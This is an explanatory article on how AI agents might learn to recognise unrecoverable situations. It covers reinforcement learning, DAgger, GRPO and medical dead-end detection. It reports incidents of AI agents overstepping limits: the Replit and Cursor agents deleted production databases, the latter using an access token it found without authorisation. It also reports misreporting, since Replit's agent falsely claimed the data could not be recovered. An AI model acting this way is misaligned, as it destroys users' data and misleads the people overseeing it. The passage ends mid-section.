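# Teaching AI agents to recognise an unrecoverable situation

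## What makes a situation unrecoverable for an agent?

An AI agent is in an unrecoverable situation when no course of action open to it offers more than a negligible chance of an acceptable outcome. The idea applies to anything that acts in steps, but it has become a practical matter with language-model agents, programs in which a large language model repeatedly issues a command and reads the result, sometimes for a hundred steps with nobody watching. These agents edit code, change databases and send messages. Much of their training is based on the assumption that a right next step exists and the agent only has to find it, but sometimes there is no such step. An agent that recognises this may still be able to stop, raise a warning or pass control to somebody with other options.

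### Acting in steps

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from the consequences of its actions. As an example, a coding agent has to move a shop's customer records to a new table layout on a live database. The *agent* is the part that chooses the commands, which here is the language model and the software around it. The *state* is everything that affects what can happen next, including the contents of the tables, the existing backups, the permissions and the time left. The agent usually sees only part of the state. An *action* is a single move, such as running a query. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, for example 1 if the run ends with the new layout in place and every record intact, and 0 otherwise.

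The *value function*, V(s), is the reward the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its current policy. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(s) is the probability of success. The *advantage* of an action compares its expected reward with the agent's average in that state: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the agent makes a backup before starting in half of its runs and starts straight away in the other half. It succeeds in 90% of the runs with a backup and 50% of the runs without one. V is then 0.7, so making the backup has an advantage of +0.2 and starting straight away has an advantage of −0.2.

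Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. A strong agent can have a much better chance than a weak one of recovering from the same broken database.

### Errors, irreversible actions, dead ends and states with no safe option

An error is an action that leaves the agent in a worse position than another available action would have. Most errors set the agent back only slightly. For example, if the agent misspells a column name, the database rejects the query and the agent corrects the spelling, losing one step.

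An irreversible action is one whose effect cannot be undone, though definitions differ over who would have to undo it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, counts an effect as irreversible if that software cannot restore the earlier state alone, as with a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds cases in which a remedy exists at prohibitive cost. Neither definition mentions harm, and this is right because an irreversible action can be harmless. If the agent correctly emails the shop's staff that maintenance has finished, nobody can unsend the message, but there is no reason to.

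A dead end is a state from which the bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does next. For example, the agent has deleted the only copy of the customer records, and new data has overwritten the disk. The value is now zero under every policy, so every action has an advantage of exactly zero, meaning that no action is better than any other. The formal theory of dead ends starts from this property. "Unrecoverable" is a looser term. It also covers situations where the chance of success is negligible, or where recovery would require actions that this agent can't take.

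A run often becomes unrecoverable without any drastic command. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent many times from successive points in its own failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. In one run, on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from step 5 and in none of 32 from step 6. Step 6 was a file search, which changed nothing, and the agent made its first edit only at step 23. But the agent's reasoning at step 6 had turned to the wrong part of the code, and it did not recover from this in any of the restarts.

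That run was not an isolated case. The authors define the point of no return as the step after which the chance of success stays negligible, and they certify it once they are 95% confident that the chance is below 15%. By that test, 23 of 47 failed runs were past the point of no return before the agent first edited the code, two of them from the start. None of the 23 was a dead end in the strict sense. The obstacle was mostly the agent's own train of thought, since the code was still intact and the authors had picked tasks on which the same agent, starting afresh, succeeded in two to six of eight attempts.

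In a no-safe-option state, every available action, including stopping, risks harm. Suppose the coding agent is halfway through the move when it finds that the new tables garble some addresses, and customers are still placing orders. If it carries on, it garbles more addresses. If it restores this morning's backup, it erases every order placed since then. If it stops, the shop ships parcels to the wrong houses. A decent outcome may still be likely, so this state need not be a dead end.

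The danger in restoring the backup is easy to reproduce. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) took four files that an agent's tool had edited and that somebody else had then edited in another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the first edit brought back the original text but erased the later work in all four files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work in all four. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged. So an agent with a merge tool and a saved copy did have a safe option in the first case.

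### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people program by describing what they want. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

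It is less clear why the agent gave the wrong answer. SaaStr speaks of deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which would explain the answer without deceit. The Stack pointed out, however, that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes.

Reports also differ on who recovered the data. Lemkin's post credits the rollback, Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", and a news report reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. All three accounts could describe a user triggering Replit's own rollback, but none gives enough detail to be sure. Analytics India Magazine repeated the agent's mistake, reporting as fact that there was no way to reverse the operation.

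The second case happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described how the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. Within nine seconds, this erased the live database and the backups stored with the volume. The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything.

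PocketOS got all its data back. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whatever the customer has set up.

The reports conflict on how long the restoration took. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that it took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts it at two days. Both can be right if the two days run from the deletion on Friday and the 30 minutes from the conversation on Sunday. The 30 minutes is harder to reconcile with Crane's first post, which describes alerting Cooper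 publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply.

A smaller conflict concerns what Railway said at first. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway's early messages indicated the data could not be recovered, whereas Crane complained only of getting no answer. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and omits the restoration. Training a system on such records would teach it that this deletion was permanent.

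### Unrecoverable for whom?

Both databases were recoverable all along, but whether a given party could recover them depended on what that party knew and could do. Waghmare and Sufi account for this in their scale for agent actions, which rates each action by the means of recovery open to whoever takes it. The scale runs from R0 (no effect) through R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable at a bounded cost) and R3 (hard to recover) to R4 (irreversible). An action is restorable only if it leaves a full record of the earlier state, the actor has the authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If recovery needs a human or an outside process, the action is rated R3. The PocketOS deletion was therefore R3 at best for the Cursor agent, although Railway's engineers could reverse it in half an hour.

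Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on how it is made. At the time, a customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, as Abdelwahab acknowledges. The same deletion sent through the programming interface, which an agent would naturally use, had no such window. Railway has since added one.

Recovery can also depend on the people asked to help. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. That may have been true, but the later recovery of PocketOS's data raises the question of whether anyone had checked the disaster backups.

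A third customer, docrocket-mad, read about that rescue and asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, but did not get it. This time a command inside a working database had wiped the tables while the volume survived, and the disaster backups did not cover that kind of loss. The customer began rebuilding the data from the database's log of changes, which only someone who knows how can do.

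The agent's skill also mattered in the coding experiments. Shen and colleagues gave two models eight attempts at each of the same 150 tasks. The larger model failed every attempt on 28 tasks, and the smaller model did so on 65.

Some runs that looked unrecoverable simply had too few steps left to finish. The main experiment gave each restarted run only the steps it had left out of 100. In a repeat of ten runs that gave every restart the full 100 steps, the sharpest fall in the chance of success came later in some of the larger model's runs and in all ten of the smaller model's.

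A situation can also become unrecoverable simply because time passes. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, one of the company's plans includes seven days of history for restoring a live database. On that plan, a deletion that can be undone on Monday may be permanent by the following Tuesday.

### Two opposite mistakes

Before the Cursor agent deleted anything, it had a task, a credential that did not work and, as far as Crane's account shows, no authorised way to fix it. It probably could not finish the task with the options it was supposed to use. It could have messaged a person who was able to sort out the credential, but it kept looking for a fix and found a destructive one. The agent later wrote that it should have asked first. A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one does identify an option the agent had.

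The first mistake is failing to see that a situation is lost, at least for the agent itself. Abdelwahab thinks this is typical of agents, which tend to keep going and sometimes make matters worse, whereas people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help. A hosting company has reasons to put the blame there, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. A report in the AI Incident Database describes how Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, misread a failed command in July 2025 and carried on until it had destroyed a user's files. In a milder case from Shen and colleagues, a run on the algebra library sympy passed its point of no return at step 4 but continued to the limit of 100 steps, wasting only computing time.

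Replit's agent made the opposite mistake, a false declaration, when it judged a recoverable situation unrecoverable. According to SaaStr, the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". If Lemkin had believed it and given up, the data might well have been lost for good, and the agent's judgment would have looked correct to anyone who read the record afterwards. Giving up too early can therefore destroy the evidence that it was a mistake, whereas persisting too long tends to leave evidence of failure.

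Training an agent simply to stop sooner will make it abandon tasks it could have finished, but training it simply to persist will lead to more searches for stray access tokens. Current incentives favour persistence. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that common benchmarks reward agents for proceeding even when they lack the information or authority to do so safely. They cite an observation that graders for web agents give a score of zero both for declining to act and for exposing a customer's card number.

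The question is how to train an agent to recognise when it has no acceptable options left, without also teaching it to give up when it or somebody it could call on can still save the situation. Another question is how to test for both abilities at once.

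## Why do corrective labels fail once recovery is impossible?

An obvious way to teach an agent to get out of trouble is to let it get into trouble and have an expert show it what to do next. The expert's answer, called a corrective label, gives the right action for a state the agent itself reached. These labels work well as long as the expert could still rescue the run from that state. Once recovery is impossible, every action the expert could recommend leads to the same failure.

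### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the trainer records the action an expert takes in each state, fits a model to predict the action from the state, and then lets the model act without the expert.

A model's first mistake can take it into states that its training data don't cover, a mismatch called covariate shift. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a self-driving car that drifts slightly towards the edge of the road. If the expert always drove in the middle of the lane, the data contain no example of steering back, and the car may drift until it leaves the road. A mistake can also lead to more of the same kind. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that has learned to brake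 whenever it was already braking, because that rule predicts a human driver's behaviour almost perfectly. If the car brakes once by mistake, it then keeps braking.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", as a remedy. It works in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
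2. Let the policy run and record every state it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation.

In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, because a weak learner acting alone would spend much of its time in states that a better learner never visits.

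### What one mistake can cost

Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, so a whole run costs at most T. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert. For behaviour cloning, Ross and colleagues give this bound on the learner's cost beyond the expert's:

extra cost ≤ T²ε

Over T steps the learner makes about Tε mistakes, and each one can spoil up to T steps. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems cloning really does this badly. For DAgger the bound is:

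extra cost ≤ uTε

The recoverability constant u limits the damage from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and leaving every later step to the expert. Then u satisfies Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, expert's action) ≤ u for every action in every state the learner reaches.

The proof starts with a run in which the expert makes every decision, then replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement changes the cost only if the two disagree, which happens with probability ε, and then by at most u. After T replacements the learner makes every decision, and the extra cost is at most uTε.

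The two bounds measure ε in different places. For cloning it is the error rate in states that the expert visits. For DAgger it is the error rate in states that the learner visits, which is harder to keep low but says more about how the learner will do. (Spencer and colleagues restate the cloning bound with the learner's own states, but Ross and colleagues state it for the expert's.)

For a run of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, the cloning bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. If the expert can undo any mistake with an added loss of 1, u is 1 and the DAgger bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u is 100 and the DAgger bound is also 100. That is the maximum loss for a run, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bringing the bound back down to 1 would require an error rate of one wrong action in 10,000.

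Ross and colleagues acknowledged that in the worst case u grows in proportion to T, and then their argument shows no advantage for interaction over cloning. Duisterhof and colleagues compare the two situations to walking across a flat field and along a narrow ridge. The walker may stumble equally often in both places.

These are worst cases, and the average can be much better. If each step carries a 1% chance of an irrecoverable fall, and every step from the fall onwards adds a loss of 1, the expected total loss over 100 steps is about 37. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning nearly matched the expert on most of the standard control benchmarks they tried, because the learner could reproduce the expert's policy almost exactly.

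Newer theory has further weakened the case against cloning. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) builds on a result in which the cloning bound does not grow with the length of the run, provided that the learner can represent the expert exactly and the total reward of a run stays below a fixed limit R. It proves that interactive labels can still be more cost-effective if each costs much less than R/μ times as much as a label from an ordinary demonstration, where μ is the recoverability constant. When one mistake can forfeit the entire reward, μ equals R, so R/μ is 1. Interactive labels cost at least as much as ordinary ones, so the proven advantage disappears. The case for interactive labels therefore still depends on recoverability, even though the cloning bound no longer grows with T².

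### Three small problems and a cliff

Spencer and colleagues built three small decision problems to isolate the effect. Each has one good state, where a step carries a penalty of 0, and a step in any other state carries a penalty of 1. The expert always knows the right action. The problems differ only in how long it takes to return to the good state after a mistake.

| Way back to the good state | Worst case for cloning | Worst case for DAgger | DAgger with T = 100, ε = 0.01 |
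|---|---|---|---|
| One step | T²ε | Tε | 1 |
| k steps | T²ε | kTε | 5, if k = 5 |
| None | T²ε | T²ε | 100 |

The formulas leave out constant factors. In the last problem, the expert can still label every state, but the labels describe a recovery that is no longer possible.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, called CLIFF, in which one wrong action drops the learner into a state that even the expert could never leave. In a contrasting example, LOOP, the learner can also stray into a state the demonstrations never covered, but one correct action brings it back.

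In CLIFF, a low error rate can be misleading. Suppose a learner always gets the first of 100 decisions wrong and copies the expert perfectly in the other 99. It falls off the cliff immediately and is penalised for almost the entire run, yet it agrees with the expert 99% of the time on the states it visits. More labels from the bottom of the cliff would only confirm that it already does what the expert would do there.

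A learner that can represent the right first action should eventually learn it, because every run passes through that decision. The danger is greatest when the learner can't copy the expert exactly, for example because it sees less than the expert does. Swamy and colleagues prove that in unrecoverable problems with runs of length T, an error rate of κ can produce a gap that grows as κT², even if the learner can ask the expert about any state. To keep the gap growing only in proportion to T, the learner's error rate has to fall as runs get longer, which is demanding for agents whose tasks keep getting longer.

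### Why every action looks the same

Let p*(s) be the highest probability of success that any policy could achieve from state s. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, Q(s, a) and V(s) both lie between 0 and p*(s), so the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), lies between −p*(s) and p*(s). In a dead end, p*(s) is 0, so every advantage is 0. In a state that is unrecoverable but not a dead end, a little signal remains. If the best possible chance of success is 1%, no action can be more than one percentage point better than the agent's average, and a trainer would need very many attempts to detect a difference that small.

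Standard reinforcement learning multiplies each adjustment to the policy by the advantage, which is zero in a dead end because every action leads to failure, so the policy doesn't change. Imitation learning still pushes the policy towards whatever action the expert named, even though any other action would have been equally unsuccessful. If a shop's only copy of its customer records is gone and the labelling form requires a next command, an expert might enter another search for backups. An agent trained on many such labels may learn to keep issuing commands.

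### When every attempt in a group fails

The same loss of signal occurs in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular way of training language models without an expert. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the difference is 0 for every attempt. The standard deviation is also 0, but *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) points out that implementations add a small number to the denominator, which makes the advantage exactly 0 instead of undefined.

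A group of continuations can start partway through an agent's run. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes training in which the model samples several continuations from one point in a tool-using run. If the task can no longer be completed from that point, every continuation fails, however many the trainer samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that any group with equal rewards contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, but notes that other parts can still be nonzero.

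A group of attempts that all fail is weak evidence of a dead end. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts and a 1% chance of success, 92% of groups contain no success. At 15%, the limit Shen and colleagues used to certify a point of no return, 27% of groups still fail completely. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that groups of eight give a usable signal at least 83% of the time when the chance of success is between 20% and 80%.

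Many of these tasks are out of reach only for the current model. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems on which practically every attempt fails. On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Giving the model the start of a solution made a substantial fraction of the dead zone learnable, so that fraction was not strictly unsolvable.

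Groups without a signal can make up much of a training run. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), all four attempts received the same reward in 69% of 800 logged groups, though this includes groups in which every attempt succeeded. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of tasks on which every attempt fails and model performance. This is weak evidence that all-failure groups cause poor performance, since a weaker model will fail more tasks anyway.

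Trainers often remove such groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys the remedies, including DAPO, which replaces uninformative groups with new samples, and GRESO, which tries to predict and skip them. This saves computing time and makes sense for teaching a model to solve tasks, but it also discards the cases from which a model might have learned to recognise that it was stuck.

Another remedy is to stop comparing attempts with the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* uses a fixed reference instead, so a failed attempt is penalised even when all the others failed too. On grade-school mathematics problems with groups of four, this raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8%. With groups of eight the gap was much smaller, 81.7% against 85.8%. The method adjusts the model to make complete failure of the group less likely. In a dead end no adjustment can do this, because complete failure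 is certain under every policy. The individual updates are no longer zero, but they are noise that averages to zero.

Failed attempts can differ in ways that the reward does not reflect. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines a group of eight failures on one problem. Four attempts used up their text allowance without running any code, and a fifth was cut short after a single failed call. The other three ran code up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a faulty algorithm. GRPO gets no training signal from this group, whereas the paper's method gives a teacher model a summary of what went wrong and trains the student on the teacher's guidance. A similar method might teach an agent to recognise when it is stuck, although the paper's method is meant to help the student solve the problem next time.

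### Corrective labels in agent training

Developers have recently applied DAgger to language-model agents, and it improves them. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small coding agents on runs in which a stronger teacher model took some of the turns and labelled every turn. Their 4-billion-parameter agent solved 27.3% of the tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. It solved 22.9% when trained on the teacher's own runs, and 23.4% when trained by acting alone while the teacher graded its choices.

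Li and colleagues mixed in the teacher's turns partly because a weak student tends to fail early, which leaves the teacher labelling the rest of runs that can no longer succeed. When the teacher takes some turns from the start, more runs reach a useful result.

In their analysis of failures, the untrained agent submitted a solution in 52.1% of runs and solved 11.2% of the tasks, so about 41% of runs ended with a wrong answer. After DAgger-style training, it submitted in 97.9% of runs, and about 71% ended with a wrong answer. Most of the untrained agent's runs without a submission ran out of steps or context, so its lower submission rate was not a sign of good judgement. But the training taught the agent to finish far more reliably than it taught it to be right, and nothing in the method rewarded it for noticing when a finished solution was wrong.

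*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a student model begins each run and an expert takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. Compared with ordinary imitation, the method produced a relative improvement in the rate of solved tasks of 14% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one.

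Before training, however, Lauffer and colleagues discarded every run in which the final code failed its tests. They also removed runs in which the agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row, because training on these loops made the model worse. Both filters are reasonable, but they leave the student with only examples of problems that the expert recovered from. The student is therefore likely to treat a bad situation as recoverable.

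A teacher can also become gradually less useful. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut off a student's solutions to mathematics problems at various points and asked a teacher, the same model with access to a reference solution, to finish them. As the teacher was given more of the student's attempt, its success rate fell if that attempt had originally ended in a wrong answer, and stayed stable or improved if the attempt had been correct.

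A bad start never makes a mathematics problem unsolvable, so the decline must come from the model's difficulty in abandoning its earlier reasoning. This resembles the matplotlib run, in which the code was intact but the agent never recovered. Wang and colleagues therefore train on only the early part of each failed attempt. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several other methods that shorten, select or reweight a teacher's feedback for the same reason.

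Robotics researchers have made a similar choice when collecting data. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) send an exploring policy only towards unfamiliar states from which a learned model predicts that the main policy can return to expert-like behaviour. This made imitation more efficient in simulated movement and manipulation tasks. The method also tends to leave out states from which recovery is impossible.

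### "Heaven or Hell"

An agent cannot always discover a dead end by trying things out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and can't tell which is which without further information. If it tries both, it may already be in Hell when it learns the answer, but if it refuses to try anything new, it may miss Heaven. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without outside help or prior knowledge.

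Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that a learner can make up for any error later. Sometimes the assumption is built into the definition of regret, the gap between the agent's reward and what a better policy would have received. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the agent spends 100 steps in Hell. A policy that started from the same place and chose Heaven would have received 100 more. But some measures of regret consider only how well the other policy would have done from the states the agent reached. In Hell the best policy also receives 0, so the agent's regret for all 100 steps is 0. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell counts as successful under such a measure.

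The rate of agreement with an expert on the learner's own states also doesn't measure the damage a disagreement causes, which is why the learner at the bottom of the cliff could score 99%. In DAgger's bound, the constant u accounts for the damage that each disagreement may have caused. A developer who watches only the rate of agreement has no such correction, and neither does anyone who grades an agent step by step against the best move still available. After the agent has destroyed the only copy of the records, it can still get full marks for every remaining step.

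Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path. The agent can ask the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations.

### What labels can still teach

Labels can still be useful in a lost run, because the advantage is zero only when every failure gets the same score. After the shop's records are gone, the agent could tell the owner at once, let the shop keep taking orders without customer data, or fill the tables with invented customers. All three score 0 if the score measures only whether the records survived. If it also counts harm, telling the owner is clearly better, and the agent can learn that from an expert's label.

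*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) describes two kinds of expert feedback. The expert can name the right action, which treats every other action as equally wrong, or estimate how bad the eventual outcome of each action would be, which also ranks the bad options. When there is no good option, the second kind is much more useful, but it is harder for the expert to give. For example, the expert has to judge how bad it is to ship parcels to the wrong houses compared with losing a morning's orders.

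Labels are also most valuable just before the point of no return. On the cliff, the right label at the edge can save nearly the full cost of the run, while a label at the bottom saves nothing. DAgger's usual training loss gives both the same weight. A learner that can't get everything right would do better to prioritise accuracy at the edge, which cost estimates encourage, unlike plain action labels. For the shop, this means teaching the agent to make a backup before the move and check that it can be restored.

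The only thing left for the agent to learn in a strict dead end is that every action has a value of zero, which is not the case in a healthy state. A model can learn to predict this difference from failed runs, without anyone having to say what the agent should have done next.

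## How can dead ends be learned from records of failure?

Researchers can't experiment on intensive care patients to see which treatments kill, so they can't reliably learn the best treatment for every condition. But hospitals hold many records of patients who died, and these may show which treatments to avoid. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used such records to develop Dead-end Discovery, a method that estimates how likely each treatment is to put a patient beyond saving.

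### Dead ends and rescue states

Suppose that every case ends in recovery or death. A medical dead end leads to death, but a patient may enter it long before dying. In MIT EECS's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian compares it to a road without an exit. The dead end includes the whole road, starting from the turn onto it.

In a rescue state, recovery is certain if the doctors choose well, because at least one treatment always leads either to recovery or to another rescue state. The patient can still die if the doctors choose badly, whereas in a dead end no treatment can prevent death. Many states are neither, such as one in which the patient has a 70% chance of recovery under the best possible care.

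### Two ways of scoring the same records

Dead-end Discovery turns the records into two separate decision problems. A step into death earns −1 in the first, and a step into recovery earns +1 in the second. Every other step in each problem earns 0.

Neither problem uses discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight, so a certain death counts as −1 however far away it is. With a discount of 10% per step, a certain death ten steps away would count as only −0.35, and that dead end would look safer than a treatment with an immediate 50% risk of death.

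Let Q_D(s, a) be the expected total reward in the first problem if the doctors give treatment a in state s and the best possible treatments afterwards. A case that ends in death totals −1 and any other case totals 0, so the expected total is the probability of death with a minus sign. Since Q_D assumes the best possible care from then on, −Q_D is the lowest probability of death that anyone could still achieve after giving treatment a. Fatemi and colleagues prove that it has three parts:

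−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, and F_D is the probability that it leads to immediate death. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both at this step but dies later despite the best care.

For example, if a treatment leads to a dead end with probability 0.5 and to immediate death with probability 0.1, the patient can still be saved in the remaining 40% of cases. A quarter of these patients die anyway, which adds 0.1 to the probability of death. Q_D is therefore −0.7, and the patient's best remaining chance of recovery is 30%.

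A state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every treatment, and a model can learn to recognise that value.

In the second problem, the corresponding quantity Q_R is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every case ends in recovery or death, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D and the second problem is redundant. But learned estimates contain errors, so Fatemi and colleagues train the two estimates separately and flag a state only when both are low.

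Both quantities depend on the eventual outcome, which an immediate score can miss. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on robot control, proves that two actions can be equally likely under a robot's policy and have the same immediate reward and cost, even though only one leaves a safe way to finish. A rule that uses only likelihood, immediate reward and immediate cost cannot distinguish them. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) trains a robot's planner on both successful and failed runs to estimate the probability of reaching the goal before a failure.

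The estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere. Every state that follows a dead end is another dead end or death, so a learner can get the values of dead ends right without knowing anything about patients who could still recover. This makes the problem much smaller than finding the best treatment for everyone. Fatemi and colleagues describe it as exponentially smaller in the simplest setting, where the learner stores a separate number for each state and treatment and starts them all at −1. But starting at −1 makes any treatment missing from the records look fatal.

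### A ceiling on each treatment

The method also limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. Fatemi and colleagues call a policy secure if it meets the following condition for every probability λ:

if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s. If a treatment has an 80% chance of causing a dead end or immediate death, a secure policy chooses it at most 20% of the time.

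The two probabilities are unknown in practice, but Q_D is enough to guarantee security:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

Because M_D cannot be negative, −Q_D is at least as large as P_D + F_D, so a ceiling of 1 + Q_D is at least as strict as the condition requires. In the example, Q_D is −0.7, so the policy may choose the treatment at most 30% of the time. The condition alone would allow 40%, because it excludes deaths that happen later despite the best care.

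In a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment, so the ceiling on each treatment's probability is zero. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so no policy can satisfy the rule. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in a poster that it is impossible to secure all policies. The method can therefore detect a dead end but can't guide the choice of treatment inside one. It scores only death and recovery, so a painful death and a peaceful one both count as −1.

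The rule can also fail outside dead ends. If a doctor has only two options and each carries a 90% risk of death, each has a ceiling of 10%, and no policy can meet both because its probabilities must total 100%. With 25 equally risky options, a policy that picks each one 4% of the time meets every ceiling, although 90% of its patients still die. The ceilings limit how often a policy picks the worst options, but meeting them does not guarantee that the policy is safe.

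### Life-Gate

Fatemi and colleagues first tested the method on Life-Gate, a small grid in which an agent must reach a "life gate" and avoid the "death gates". The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. In some areas, it has a 40% chance at each step of drifting right whatever it does. In the dead-end zone, its choices have no effect, and at each step it moves right with probability 70% and otherwise stays put, until it reaches a death gate. The agent sees only its own position, so it gets no signal that it has entered the zone.

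The learner estimated values for both decision problems, and the authors stopped training early to leave some errors in the estimates. Apart from a few mistaken squares, only the dead-end zone had a value of −1 in the first problem and 0 in the second. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated the zone from most of the other squares. One corner outside the zone wrongly looked like a dead end in the second problem, and some squares in the top row of the zone didn't pass the test for a dead end.

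A looser threshold of −0.2 gave an earlier warning, when the agent could still turn back. All this is easy to check in Life-Gate because, unlike in a hospital, the designers know which states are dead ends and the learner can visit every state many times.

### The sepsis study

The main study used records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these, 17,730 survived and 1,881 died. The records came from one hospital in Boston and covered 44 measurements, such as blood pressure and age, in four-hour blocks. Each block had 25 possible treatments, which paired one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

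The researchers trained three neural networks. The first condensed a patient's history into a description of the current state, which it learned to do by predicting the next set of measurements. The other two estimated Q_D and Q_R for each of the 25 treatments. Deaths were rare, so every training batch of 64 steps included two final steps from patients who had died. The researchers held out 20% of the patients for testing (2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors).

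A treatment got a red flag if its Q_D was below −0.25 and its Q_R was below 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag were −0.15 and 0.85. To judge a state, the researchers applied the same thresholds to the median of the 25 estimates. The table gives the share of patients whose state had each flag.

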